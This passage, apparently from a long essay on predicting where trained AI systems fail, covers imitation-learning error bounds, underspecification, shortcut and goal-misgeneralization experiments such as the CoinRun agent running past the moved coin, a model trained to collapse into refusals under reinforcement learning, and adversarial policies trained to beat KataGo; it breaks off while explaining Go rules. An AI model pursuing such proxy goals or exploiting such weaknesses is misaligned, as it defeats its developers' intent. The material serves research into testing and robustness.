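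The limit depends on how common A is in the distribution used to measure e, usually the training distribution. Suppose 2% of a driving policy's recordings are from night-time, but the policy does 40% of its driving at night. If it failed in 5% of night episodes and never by day, its failure rate could be 0.1% on the recordings but would be 2% in use, twenty times what its developers measured. In general, if no situation is more than k times as common in use as in training, the failure rate in use is at most k times e, but no such k exists if the policy meets situations that were absent from training.

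Correcting failures in a rare region A also does little to lower the average failure rate. A change that lowers the failure rate in A by d lowers the average by P(A) × d. Suppose A makes up one episode in 10,000, the policy fails in half of those episodes, and its average failure rate is 0.1%. Removing every failure in A lowers the average to 0.095%. If the same change raises the failure rate elsewhere by 0.006 percentage points, the average gets worse, and training will tend to undo the change.

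Developers who know about a rarely visited region can compensate by showing it to the policy more often than it naturally occurs. The loss function also affects how much rare situations influence training. Imitation training minimises the sum of −log π(a | o), where π(a | o) is the probability the policy gives the human's action a after observation o. Unlike the failure rate, this sum penalises confident mistakes heavily. An action adds 0.01 to the sum if the policy gave it a probability of 99%, but 13.8 if the policy gave it one chance in a million. A rare situation can therefore affect training more than its frequency suggests, provided it occurs in the data at all.

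### Equal scores, different behaviour

A test on the training distribution can also fail to distinguish models that behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution.

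The paper's simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and less than 5% in the second. The version that training produces depends on the initial value of D.

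D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was almost no use for predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

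The average copy lost 56 points to pixelation, and the seed moved that result by only a few points either way. A tester who knew that the training images were sharp could have guessed that pixelation would cause a loss like this.

The team found a similar spread in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten versions, which differed only in the random starting point of the last training stage, varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. Using a new camera is normal for a hospital, so this is a shifted situation. The new camera's sample had only 287 images, but the researchers checked that its size did not easily explain the wider spread.

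A tester therefore can't assume that a failure found in one model will be equally bad in its retrained successor. But testers can look for weak spots by comparing the answers of retrained copies. If two copies give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so this method, like the test for framing effects, needs no answer key. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary images and on 51% of images that showed the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. The method misses any mistake that all the copies make in the same way.

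### How one mistake leads to others

A driving policy's actions, unlike an image classifier's answers, partly determine what it observes next, so a small error can put the policy in a situation that its training data don't contain. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how much this can worsen a policy's performance. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates their result.

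A policy imitates an expert for T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let e now be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's, measured on the states that the expert visits. The argument runs as follows:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy is in states the expert would have visited, so e applies. If e is the same at every step, the chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most e.
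2. After that mistake, the policy may be in states the expert never showed it. The value of e gives no information about these, so every remaining step may cost 1.
3. A first mistake at step 1 can spoil T steps, one at step 2 can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about T²e/2.

If mistakes come early, the cost can reach T²e. A policy that always errs at the first of 1,000 steps and never errs in the expert's states after that has an average error of 0.001, but it may do badly for the whole run. The general bound is therefore

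extra cost ≤ T²e.

For e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, T²e is 1,000. A run of 1,000 steps can't lose more than 1,000 steps, so the bound rules out nothing at this length. The table compares the bound with two simple cases. In the first, the policy errs with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers. In the second, it has the same error rate in the states it visits, and each mistake loses five steps.

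| Steps T | General bound T²e | Cost if the policy never recovers | Cost if each mistake costs five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 9,001 | 50 |

If a policy can't recover from mistakes, lengthening the task from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies its total error by about 75. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic worst case for a language model that learns from text written by a larger one. The smaller model trains on the larger model's sentences but has to continue its own when it generates text.

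States that the expert never visits have a frequency of zero in training, so e/P(A) puts no limit on the failure rate there. They can still be common in use. For example, in the middle row of the table, the policy that never recovers spends more than a third of its steps in them. The policy causes this shift itself, without an opponent or bad luck in the environment.

Before seeing any failure, a tester can roughly describe the situations that training rarely visits as states slightly off the expert's path. For example, a tester of a driving policy could start the car half a metre from the centre of the lane and see whether it returns. Checking the policy against more human recordings would miss the problem, because human drivers seldom leave the lane. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in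 control.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a policy on them.
2. Run this policy and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

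If an early policy drifted towards the kerb, the data now include examples of cars near the kerb and the steering that would bring them back. At the end, the developers keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

The guarantee depends on u, the largest cost that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy's error rate is e in the states it visits itself, its cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTe. The argument starts with a run in which the expert makes every decision, then hands the decisions over to the policy one step at a time. Each of the T handovers adds at most u times the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at that step.

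When an expert can correct any mistake within about five steps, such as a drift within the lane, u is about 5, and the bound for T = 1,000 and e = 0.001 is 5 (the last column of the table). No expert can undo driving off a bridge, so if that mistake is possible, u can be as large as T, and uTe is again T²e.

In the T²e bound, e is the error on the expert's states, but in the uTe bound it is the error on the learner's own states, which are more varied and may be harder to get right. DAgger guarantees that after enough rounds, some policy in the sequence does about as well on its own states as the best single policy does on all the states collected. If no policy of the kind being trained can follow the expert both in the lane and near the kerb, the best policy's error may be well above 0.001.

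The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true of deep networks. The number of rounds needed grows about in proportion to T even with unlimited runs in each round, and about as T² with only a few. Someone has to answer all the queries, and a human driver may find it hard to say how far they would have turned the wheel when watching a recording of a car they weren't driving.

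### When the quadratic cost disappears, and when it gets worse

The bound T²e takes the error per step, e, as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how much worse the learned policy performs than the demonstrator as a function of the number of demonstrations, n. In the older analysis, e shrinks in proportion to 1/n however long each demonstration is, so the bound is proportional to T²/n.

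Training with the −log π loss can provably limit the chance of error over a whole run, not only at each step. The log-probabilities of the single steps add up to the log-probability of the whole demonstration, so minimising the loss fits whole demonstrations at once. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner uses one model for all steps and can represent the expert exactly. Then the chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once during a run shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If this chance is 0.001 and each step adds at most 1 to the cost, the expected extra cost over 1,000 steps is at most about 1. If 0.001 is instead the chance of departing at each step, and the policy never recovers, the expected extra cost can reach about 368.

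Under these conditions, querying the expert, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement. Foster and colleagues also trained policies to imitate a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, and found that these policies did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

Often the learner can't represent the expert's policy. A human driver who hears a siren may pull over before the ambulance is in view, and a policy that has only cameras can't reproduce that. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that error can then grow with T again, even if the learner's class contains a model close to the expert. Training with the −log π loss can return a model whose error, on a standard measure of distance between distributions, exceeds the close model's by a factor that grows with T. Any training objective that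 adds up separate losses for each step has this limitation. A known method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical.

Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) fit this account. The performance loss from imitation rose strongly with task length, and the loss from DAgger rose less. An earlier experiment on similar tasks had found little growth when the learner could represent its expert, so the paper suggests that poor representation matters more than a shortage of data. Other differences between the two sets of experiments may have contributed to the different results.

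Mistakes by the expert cause a separate difficulty. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose action is replaced by noise with some probability at each step, and a learner that should match the expert's noise-free performance. If the learner only has recordings, the number it needs grows exponentially with T. When noise affects 1% of steps and T is 1,000, the exponential factor is about 24,000, because only about one recording in 23,000 is entirely free of noise. At 0.1%, the factor is below 3. If the learner can query the same noisy expert about states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only as T², and it needs fewer in some cases.

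A robot's steering angle or motor force can also be slightly wrong, and the error can grow. An error of 0.001 that doubles at every step passes 1 after ten steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in the worst case the error grows exponentially with T even when the learner does as well as possible on the expert's states, and that longer demonstrations don't help. The walking robot also had continuous actions but showed no such growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: having the policy commit to several actions at a time, and collecting demonstrations that explore beyond the expert's usual path.

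Querying the expert has a further advantage when the learner is too small to copy it. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that a learner which can ask about its own states only has to represent how well the expert could expect to do after each action. It doesn't have to reproduce every choice, such as which of two equally good routes the expert takes. They also prove that recordings of the expert alone can't provide this advantage in general. In their experiments, the gain over other methods was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the number of queries in their guarantee grows as T⁵, where T is the number of steps in the task, so for a task of 1,000 steps the theorem shows only that the method works in principle.

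### Does training remove exploitable behaviour?

The weighting by P(A) also appears in an argument about trade. Suppose a system with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. A trader who starts by swapping the system's A for C can then swap C for B and B for A. The system ends up with what it started with but is three pence poorer, which makes it exploitable in Adam Bales's terms.

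Bales thinks advanced AI systems won't necessarily be free of such weaknesses. Some writers expect them to be, because developers put great effort into making systems competent, and it is incompetent to lose money on a series of trades that ends where it began. But a system gains nothing from immunity to a trade that nobody will offer it. To exploit the system, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the trades. Even a perfectly consistent system can lose money to a fraudster or to someone who knows the stock market better.

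Making a system unexploitable also takes effort that developers could spend on improving it in other ways, and full consistency across every possible situation would take an unmanageable amount of computation. Companies keep using boards that decide by majority vote, even though such boards can have circular preferences. Bales concludes that optimisation will push systems towards unexploitable behaviour mainly in the situations they are likely to encounter, and more strongly where exploitation is a serious risk. He adds that in current machine learning this pressure acts in a training environment, so its effects should be clearest in similar environments.

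Correcting a weakness in region A is worthwhile if P(A), the probability of encountering that region in an episode, times the loss per encounter exceeds the cost of the correction per episode. If a trader offers the three-penny loop once in 100,000 deals, removing the weakness saves an average of 0.00003 pence per deal, which is less than almost any correction would cost.

The argument therefore depends on correcting an inconsistency having a significant downside. Bales's reasons for expecting one apply best to a system that would have to remove every inconsistency, but removing one particular inconsistency may have almost no downside.

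Bales's conclusion also requires that what a system learns in common situations carries over poorly to rare ones. A system that has learned from everyday deals to compare what it holds now with what it held at the start will refuse the loop of trades even with goods it has never traded before. A driving policy that brakes for anything solid in its lane will brake for a sofa without having been trained on sofas. If learned rules usually carry over this well, rarity does much less harm than the formula implies. Otherwise, Bales's conclusion is about right.

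An opponent can change P(A) after training has finished. A trader who discovers the loop can offer it repeatedly instead of waiting for the hundred-thousandth deal. Anyone can look for such weaknesses in a public chatbot by trial and error, so knowledge of its preferences is easier to get than Bales's conditions might suggest. Bales does note that an adversary could target any exploitable preference. Developers can retrain the system once they notice, but until then it loses money in a situation that was too rare in training to be worth correcting.

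### Possible failures and actual ones

These results show only which failures are possible. A policy that fails in 0.1% of episodes of every kind has the same average failure rate, e = 0.001, as one that always fails in a particular thousandth of episodes and never in the rest. Both satisfy f(A) ≤ e/P(A), so a developer who knows only the average can't tell which of the two they have.

The bounds don't imply that a failure region has a simple description either. Suppose situations differ in 20 yes/no features, such as whether it is dark, whether the road is wet and whether there is a cyclist ahead, which makes about a million possible situations. A description that fixes ten of the features picks out 1,024 situations, and there are about 189 million such descriptions. The number of possible sets of 1,024 situations has more than 3,500 digits. Nearly all of these sets are so irregular that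 the only way to describe one is to list its members, and a policy that failed on such a set would satisfy the same bounds. Real policies probably fail in more orderly ways, because neural networks tend to treat similar situations alike, but the bounds neither use nor prove this tendency.

Even a region with a short description may not be identifiable. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. Two such networks with different random weights, trained on the same data, have the same average error. Yet for either network, some small shift applied equally to every input roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. A single direction describes the shift completely, but that direction depends on the random weights, so knowing the training data and method would not be enough to find it.

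## Controlled experiments on shortcuts in trained systems

Researchers can better predict where a network will fail if they design its training environment themselves. They make two cues occur together throughout training, separate them afterwards, and see which one the trained system follows. If it follows the unintended cue, it has learned a shortcut, a rule that relies on a cue that predicts success in training but not everywhere.

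The researchers can describe the critical inputs before the test, because these are the ones on which the two cues conflict. They can't be sure the system will fail on them, because it may have learned the intended cue.

### Networks that learn heuristics

In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2021) asked whether training alone can produce an ecologically rational rule, meaning a simple rule that suits a given environment. They trained neural networks to choose the better of two options, each described by four numerical features. Hidden weights on the features determined which option was better. Each network saw a pair, guessed, and then received the answer. After ten pairs, a new task began with new weights. Over many tasks, the networks got better at inferring new weights from a few examples, which is called meta-learning.

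The researchers used three environments. In the first, the features always came in order of importance. In the second, a higher feature value always counted in an option's favour. The third had neither regularity. Training also penalised complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to store the network's parameters.

The network trained on ordered features came to rely on the first feature alone, much as the take-the-best heuristic stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options. When all features counted in an option's favour, the network weighted them equally. When the features were neither ordered nor all favourable, it weighted each one separately. Without the complexity penalty, a network trained on ordered features leaned towards the first feature early in each task but often combined several features later.

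If we know that a network relies on the first feature, we can predict where it will fail. Suppose the four features are independent and normally distributed, with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1. A rule that looks only at the first feature picks the better option in 83% of comparisons. If the environment changes so that the second feature has weight 3 and the others have weight 1, the same rule is right only 59% of the time.

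Changing a network's training environment also changes which problems it gets wrong. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Claude 2 to invent about 10,000 everyday classification problems, such as telling healthy from unhealthy foods by their sodium, fat and protein. They trained one network on these problems and a second network of the same design on artificial problems in which a weighted sum of the features always determined the category.

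Both networks then took a classic test from 1961, in which people sort eight objects that differ in shape, size and colour into two categories. In the easiest version, a single feature decides the category. In another, the category depends on two features together, so black triangles and white squares form one category, and white triangles and black squares form the other. The hardest version has no pattern, so people have to memorise all eight objects. People learn the combination version fairly quickly, and so did the network trained on everyday problems. The network trained on weighted sums did as badly on that version as on the one with no pattern. This was predictable from its training problems, because no weighted sum of the three features can separate the two categories.

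A later study, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025), did the same with numerical relationships, such as the one between calories eaten and body weight. About three quarters of the generated relationships were straight lines, and most of those sloped upwards. The trained network's mean squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones. Training had included fewer falling lines, though they are neither unusual nor intrinsically harder than rising ones.

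### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses a computer game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to run and jump through randomly generated levels and rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually dodged the obstacles as skilfully as before, ran past the coin and stopped at the end of the level.

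During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the intended goal. Putting the coin in a random place in only about 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it.

In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Matthew Barnett had proposed this experiment and predicted its result on the forum LessWrong in 2019, before it was run.

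The result of a third game was harder to predict. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then faced a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It tended to choose the gem. A tester could have seen from the training mazes that colour and shape always went together and that a test should separate them, but could not have predicted that the agent would follow the colour.

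These experiments are several years old, and the agents were small networks trained only on their games. A current language model has been trained on text about coins and might infer what the designers wanted. But two goals can earn the same reward regardless of the network's size.

### Which rule does training pick?

To predict the agent's choice of the gem, we would need to know which of several rules training prefers when all of them fit the data. One answer is that it prefers the simplest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, analyse an idealised learner that always returns the shortest rule consistent with its training examples. If that rule takes L bits to write down and there are n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

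error rate on new cases from the same distribution ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 100,000 examples, a rule of 1,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.7%. It applies to whichever rule the learner returns, including a shortcut. If the shortcut is shorter than the intended rule, this learner will always return the shortcut, and the shortcut's low error rate on familiar cases will not reveal this.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on language models that evaluate nested expressions. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) while keeping only the last digit, a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares that to get 16 and keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. A model that writes all its steps into one long text has access to every earlier result. If an inner result always equals the final answer in training, the model can learn to copy that result instead of doing the calculation.

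The researchers compared this model with one that works on each sub-problem in a separate, initially empty context and passes back only the answer. That context doesn't contain the numbers that make the shortcut possible. With enough training data, both models did well on problems like those in training. On problems with only modestly longer workings, accuracy collapsed for the model that wrote everything into one text, while the other model stayed accurate.

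Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, give evidence that a shortcut becomes less attractive as it gets longer. They trained networks from scratch to continue a pattern. After "cat dog cat, sun hat", the right answer is "sun", because the third word repeats the first. After "cat dog dog, sun hat", it is "hat", because the third word repeats the second. (The real experiment used arbitrary symbols.)

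In the most biased version of the training data, half of the vocabulary appeared only in the role of "cat" and the other half only in the role of "dog". A network could then ignore the repetition and just memorise which half each word belonged to. If the third word was a "cat" word, the answer was the first of the two new words, and if it was a "dog" word, the answer was the second. To check whether a network was using a shortcut like this, Li and Webb swapped the roles of the two halves in the test.

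With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained on fully biased data were nearly perfect on ordinary test questions but failed when the halves were swapped. With a much larger vocabulary, they passed the swapped test at every level of bias. Li and Webb had expected more varied data to make shortcuts less viable. The idea of the shortest rule may explain the result, because the shortcut needs an entry for every word and so is 100 times longer with 10,000 words than with 100, while the intended rule stays the same length. Simple networks without the attention mechanism used in language models behaved the same way, so the data seem to matter more than the design.

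Training length also matters. To test whether a network represented the pattern internally, Li and Webb replaced its representation of one pattern with that of the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. With unbiased data of 500 words or more, the answer changed to match nearly every time. With 50 or 100 words, it almost never did when the networks first became accurate, but it often did after much longer training. A tester who examines a network as soon as its scores look good may therefore find a shortcut that further training would have removed.

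Training on varied data does not always teach a network the intended rule. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a network trained on many small artificial languages could combine words in new ways much as people do. In these languages, "fep" might mean a red disc and "fep blicket" three red discs. No training phrase stood for more than eight discs, so a word could mean "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times".

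Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, retested the network and found that it performed poorly on rules even slightly outside its training range, which was predictable from the eight-disc limit. But the network also behaved inconsistently on many problems of the kind it had trained on, and nothing in the description of the training data suggested that it would.

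### Models built to fail

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at questions it could already answer. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model that was bound to get worse in this way if their account of training was right.

In one experiment, researchers put one of two labels, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice science question from a school-level benchmark. They then trained a model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. Each reply starts with the character's name. After this stage of training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

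The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only, rewarding each correct answer. The model soon answered as Alice every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% it had scored before any of this training. On the same questions labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and its accuracy on label A fell sharply.

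The mathematics treats the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has weight wᵢ in the mixture and earns an average reward of rᵢ in training, and R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Each weight depends on an underlying score, so that a policy with a higher score gets a larger share. Training changes the score of policy i at the rate

wᵢ (rᵢ − R).

Weight shifts from policies that earn less than average to those that earn more. Alice's weight grows relative to Bob's because Bob's refusals earn nothing on label A. The formula does not include how a policy would behave on label B.

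Under the formula, when two policies earn the same top reward, the gap between their scores grows at a rate proportional to the gap between their weights. The policy that starts with more weight therefore increases its lead for as long as worse policies remain in the mixture. If "get the coin" and "go to the end" were two such policies, training would favor whichever had more weight at the start. A tester would have to examine the untrained model to find out which one that was, since both earn the same reward.

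In a larger version with 20 policies and six labels, each policy answered questions under three labels and refused the rest. Training on three of the labels raised accuracy on them to about 60% and reduced it to zero on the other three. Another version used years as labels. After training on 2025 and then on 2026, the model answered questions labelled with either year but still refused every question labelled 2027. A further version replaced the artificial labels with two benchmarks, one of reading comprehension and one of science. Training on either one still reduced accuracy on the other to zero in every run.

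Barzdukas and colleagues chose which inputs would fail when they wrote the characters, so their results are not evidence that testers can predict natural failures. The results do show that a model's score on the training tasks can rise while its score elsewhere falls. No one knows whether ordinary language models contain anything like Alice and Bob, and Barzdukas and colleagues warn that their experiments are small and synthetic.

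### Predicting errors from how common a text is

Commercial language models are harder to make predictions about, because outsiders didn't design their training and can't inspect most of it. But outsiders know that these models spent most of their training predicting the next word of Internet text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, used this fact to predict that a model would make more errors when the correct answer is improbable text, when the input is improbable text, and when the task is rare on the Internet. They expected this even for tasks in which probability should be irrelevant, such as reversing a list.

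A shift cipher illustrates the reasoning. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and only one sentence is the correct decoding, however odd. But a network that decodes imperfectly may be left with several candidates, and its training to predict text will favour the most natural one. If the decoding alone makes the correct sentence six times as likely as a near miss, but the near miss is ten times as likely as a piece of English, the model will output the near miss.

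McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. They deliberately chose tasks that would produce errors, because a model that is always right can't show which inputs are harder. These are some of their results for GPT-4:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common or probable | Accuracy, rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
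| Encode text with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Frequency of the variant | 42% | 23% |

All three predictions held, though the input's probability mattered less than the answer's. Task frequency could matter even when the rare variant was no more complicated than the common one. People on the Internet use a shift of 13 more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12, and GPT-4 did much better with 13. It also did well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly with a similar formula that has no special use.

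A correct prediction can still be of limited help in finding failures. GPT-4 fails to decode 49% of probable sentences and 87% of improbable ones, so in a test with equal numbers of each, the improbable half contains only 64% of the failures.

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2024, Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 with this kind of written reasoning. The Decoder reported that accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer, what the models had memorised in training and the number of reasoning steps. For GPT-4, changing only the probability of the answer moved accuracy from 26% to 70%.

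OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first of its models trained specifically to reason in this way. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the shift cipher, o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Both figures are far better than GPT-4's, but o1's failures were more concentrated in the improbable sentences, which would account for 87% of its failures in an equal mixture of the two kinds. o1 also tended to use more words of hidden reasoning on the improbable sentences.

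The evidence for the prediction about rare tasks was weaker. In each of five pairs of tasks, o1 scored about the same on the common task and the rare one. For example, it was nearly perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words. McCoy and colleagues suspected that these tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the sentences to be decoded were less probable, it was also better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12.

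GPT-4 and o1 are both old models, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a model from 2026. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses the cipher to find which shifts a model favours to begin with. It gives models a ciphertext with no evidence for any particular shift and asks which shift produced it. A tester could use the answers to choose which ciphers to try, but they don't measure how often a model decodes those ciphers wrongly. Current models may well decode all of McCoy and colleagues' sentences correctly, especially if they can run code. Testing the prediction would then require harder tasks, or a count of the words a model uses to reach the right answer.

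### Even losses and unfamiliar games

The experiments so far look for particular inputs on which a system fails badly. When a whole dataset changes, accuracy often falls much more predictably. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many image classifiers on familiar test sets and on shifted ones, which included new photographs of the same kinds of object, satellite images from later years, and pictures from wildlife cameras in new places. In most cases, a classifier's accuracy on the familiar images predicted its accuracy on the shifted ones very well.

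The relationship was close to a straight line after a rescaling that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal distribution. To take made-up values, let a = 1 and b = −0.4. A classifier that gets 90% of the familiar images right would then get 81% of the shifted ones right, and one that gets 75% right would drop to 61%.

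Classifiers with the same score on familiar images mostly had similar scores on the shifted images, even when their designs were quite different. This suggests that they hadn't each learned their own peculiar shortcuts, which would often have made their scores on the shifted images very different. A developer who faces this kind of shift might do better to improve the classifier generally than to look for special weaknesses.

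But the classifiers could show this regular pattern even if they all lost their accuracy on the same few kinds of picture, and overall scores would not reveal that concentration. Miller and colleagues also found shifts where the line predicted accuracy poorly, including some artificial image corruptions and slides of tissue from a different hospital. The retrained copies that matched on ordinary photographs but differed on pixelated ones are another example.

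Unfamiliarity is also not a permanent obstacle. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI systems handle new problems, released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small computer games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The best AI system at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's corrected figures. At that point, it looked as if anyone could have predicted that AI systems would fail at games without instructions.

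The foundation reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra's score comes from the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparison. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with different software, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Much of Astra's apparent failure on new games therefore depended on the software around it.

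The scores alone don't show why newer models did better. They may be better at working out unfamiliar rules, or their developers may have trained them on similar games, making these games less unfamiliar. Either way, a tester who relied on the March result in September would have expected failures in the wrong place.

### How good were the predictions?

In nearly all of these experiments, someone could describe the critical inputs before the test. This makes such failures look more predictable than they are, because the researchers usually chose the cue, arranged for it to mislead the network and then reported that it did. An experiment in which the network does not rely on the cue is less likely to be published.

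McCoy and colleagues tested o1 and reported where their predictions fell short. The model was less accurate when the answer was improbable in all four tasks where they tested this, but the rarity of the task made no clear difference to accuracy in any of the original five pairs. o1 used noticeably more reasoning on the rare task in only two of those pairs.

Training data are a good guide to which cues a test should separate, but they are less reliable for predicting which cue the system will follow, as the yellow gem experiment showed. A preference for short rules might help predict this, but nobody can yet measure the length of a rule inside a large network well enough to make that prediction. Testers can instead plan for both outcomes and run a few trials to see which occurs.

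None of the experiments measures how often the critical inputs come up in use. Few people ask a chatbot to decode a cipher, so those errors probably make up a tiny share of its failures. The same preference for probable text would do more harm in ordinary work if it led a model to "correct" an unusual surname, a part number or a misprint that the user asked it to copy exactly. A tester could try those cases next, and count how often they occur in an office's documents.

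## Trained opponents and the failures of Go programs

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun already knew which cue they wanted to test. Nobody has a list of cues to test in a strong Go program, which learned to play from millions of games against itself. Researchers can instead look for its weaknesses by training a second policy solely to beat it. They call the second policy an adversarial policy, or adversary, and its target the victim.

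Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced the approach in 2020 with simulated humanoids that wrestled each other or tried to run past a blocker. One blocker learned to crumple to the ground, and the runner often fell over too. These victims were well below human skill, which may be why they were easy to beat. Weak play doesn't explain the failures of the best Go programs, which play far better than almost any human.

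### How to train an adversary

KataGo, a free Go program released in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. For each board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore likely continuations one position at a time. Each step is called a visit, and KataGo plays better with more visits per move.

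Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against KataGo with a method they call victim-play:

1. Freeze the victim, so that it stops learning.
2. Let an adversary whose network starts with random weights play many games against it.
3. Train the adversary's network only on the adversary's own turns. Training on the victim's moves as well would teach it to play like the victim.
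4. When the adversary wins often enough, replace the victim with a stronger version and continue. The first victims are early versions of KataGo without search, and the last is a recent version with a lot of search.

The adversary also searches before each move. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of it. This adversary uses the victim's network instead, so the attacker must be able to run a copy of the victim but does not need to see its weights.

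Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats, because a win alone could mean only that the adversary is better at Go, not that KataGo has a weak spot. Both of the adversaries they trained lost even to human amateurs.

A successful adversary proves that legal moves can lead to situations in which the victim fails. Much less can be concluded when training doesn't produce one, because a longer or different training run might have worked.

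### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player who fills every empty point next to an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, for example because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent can't fill at the same time.

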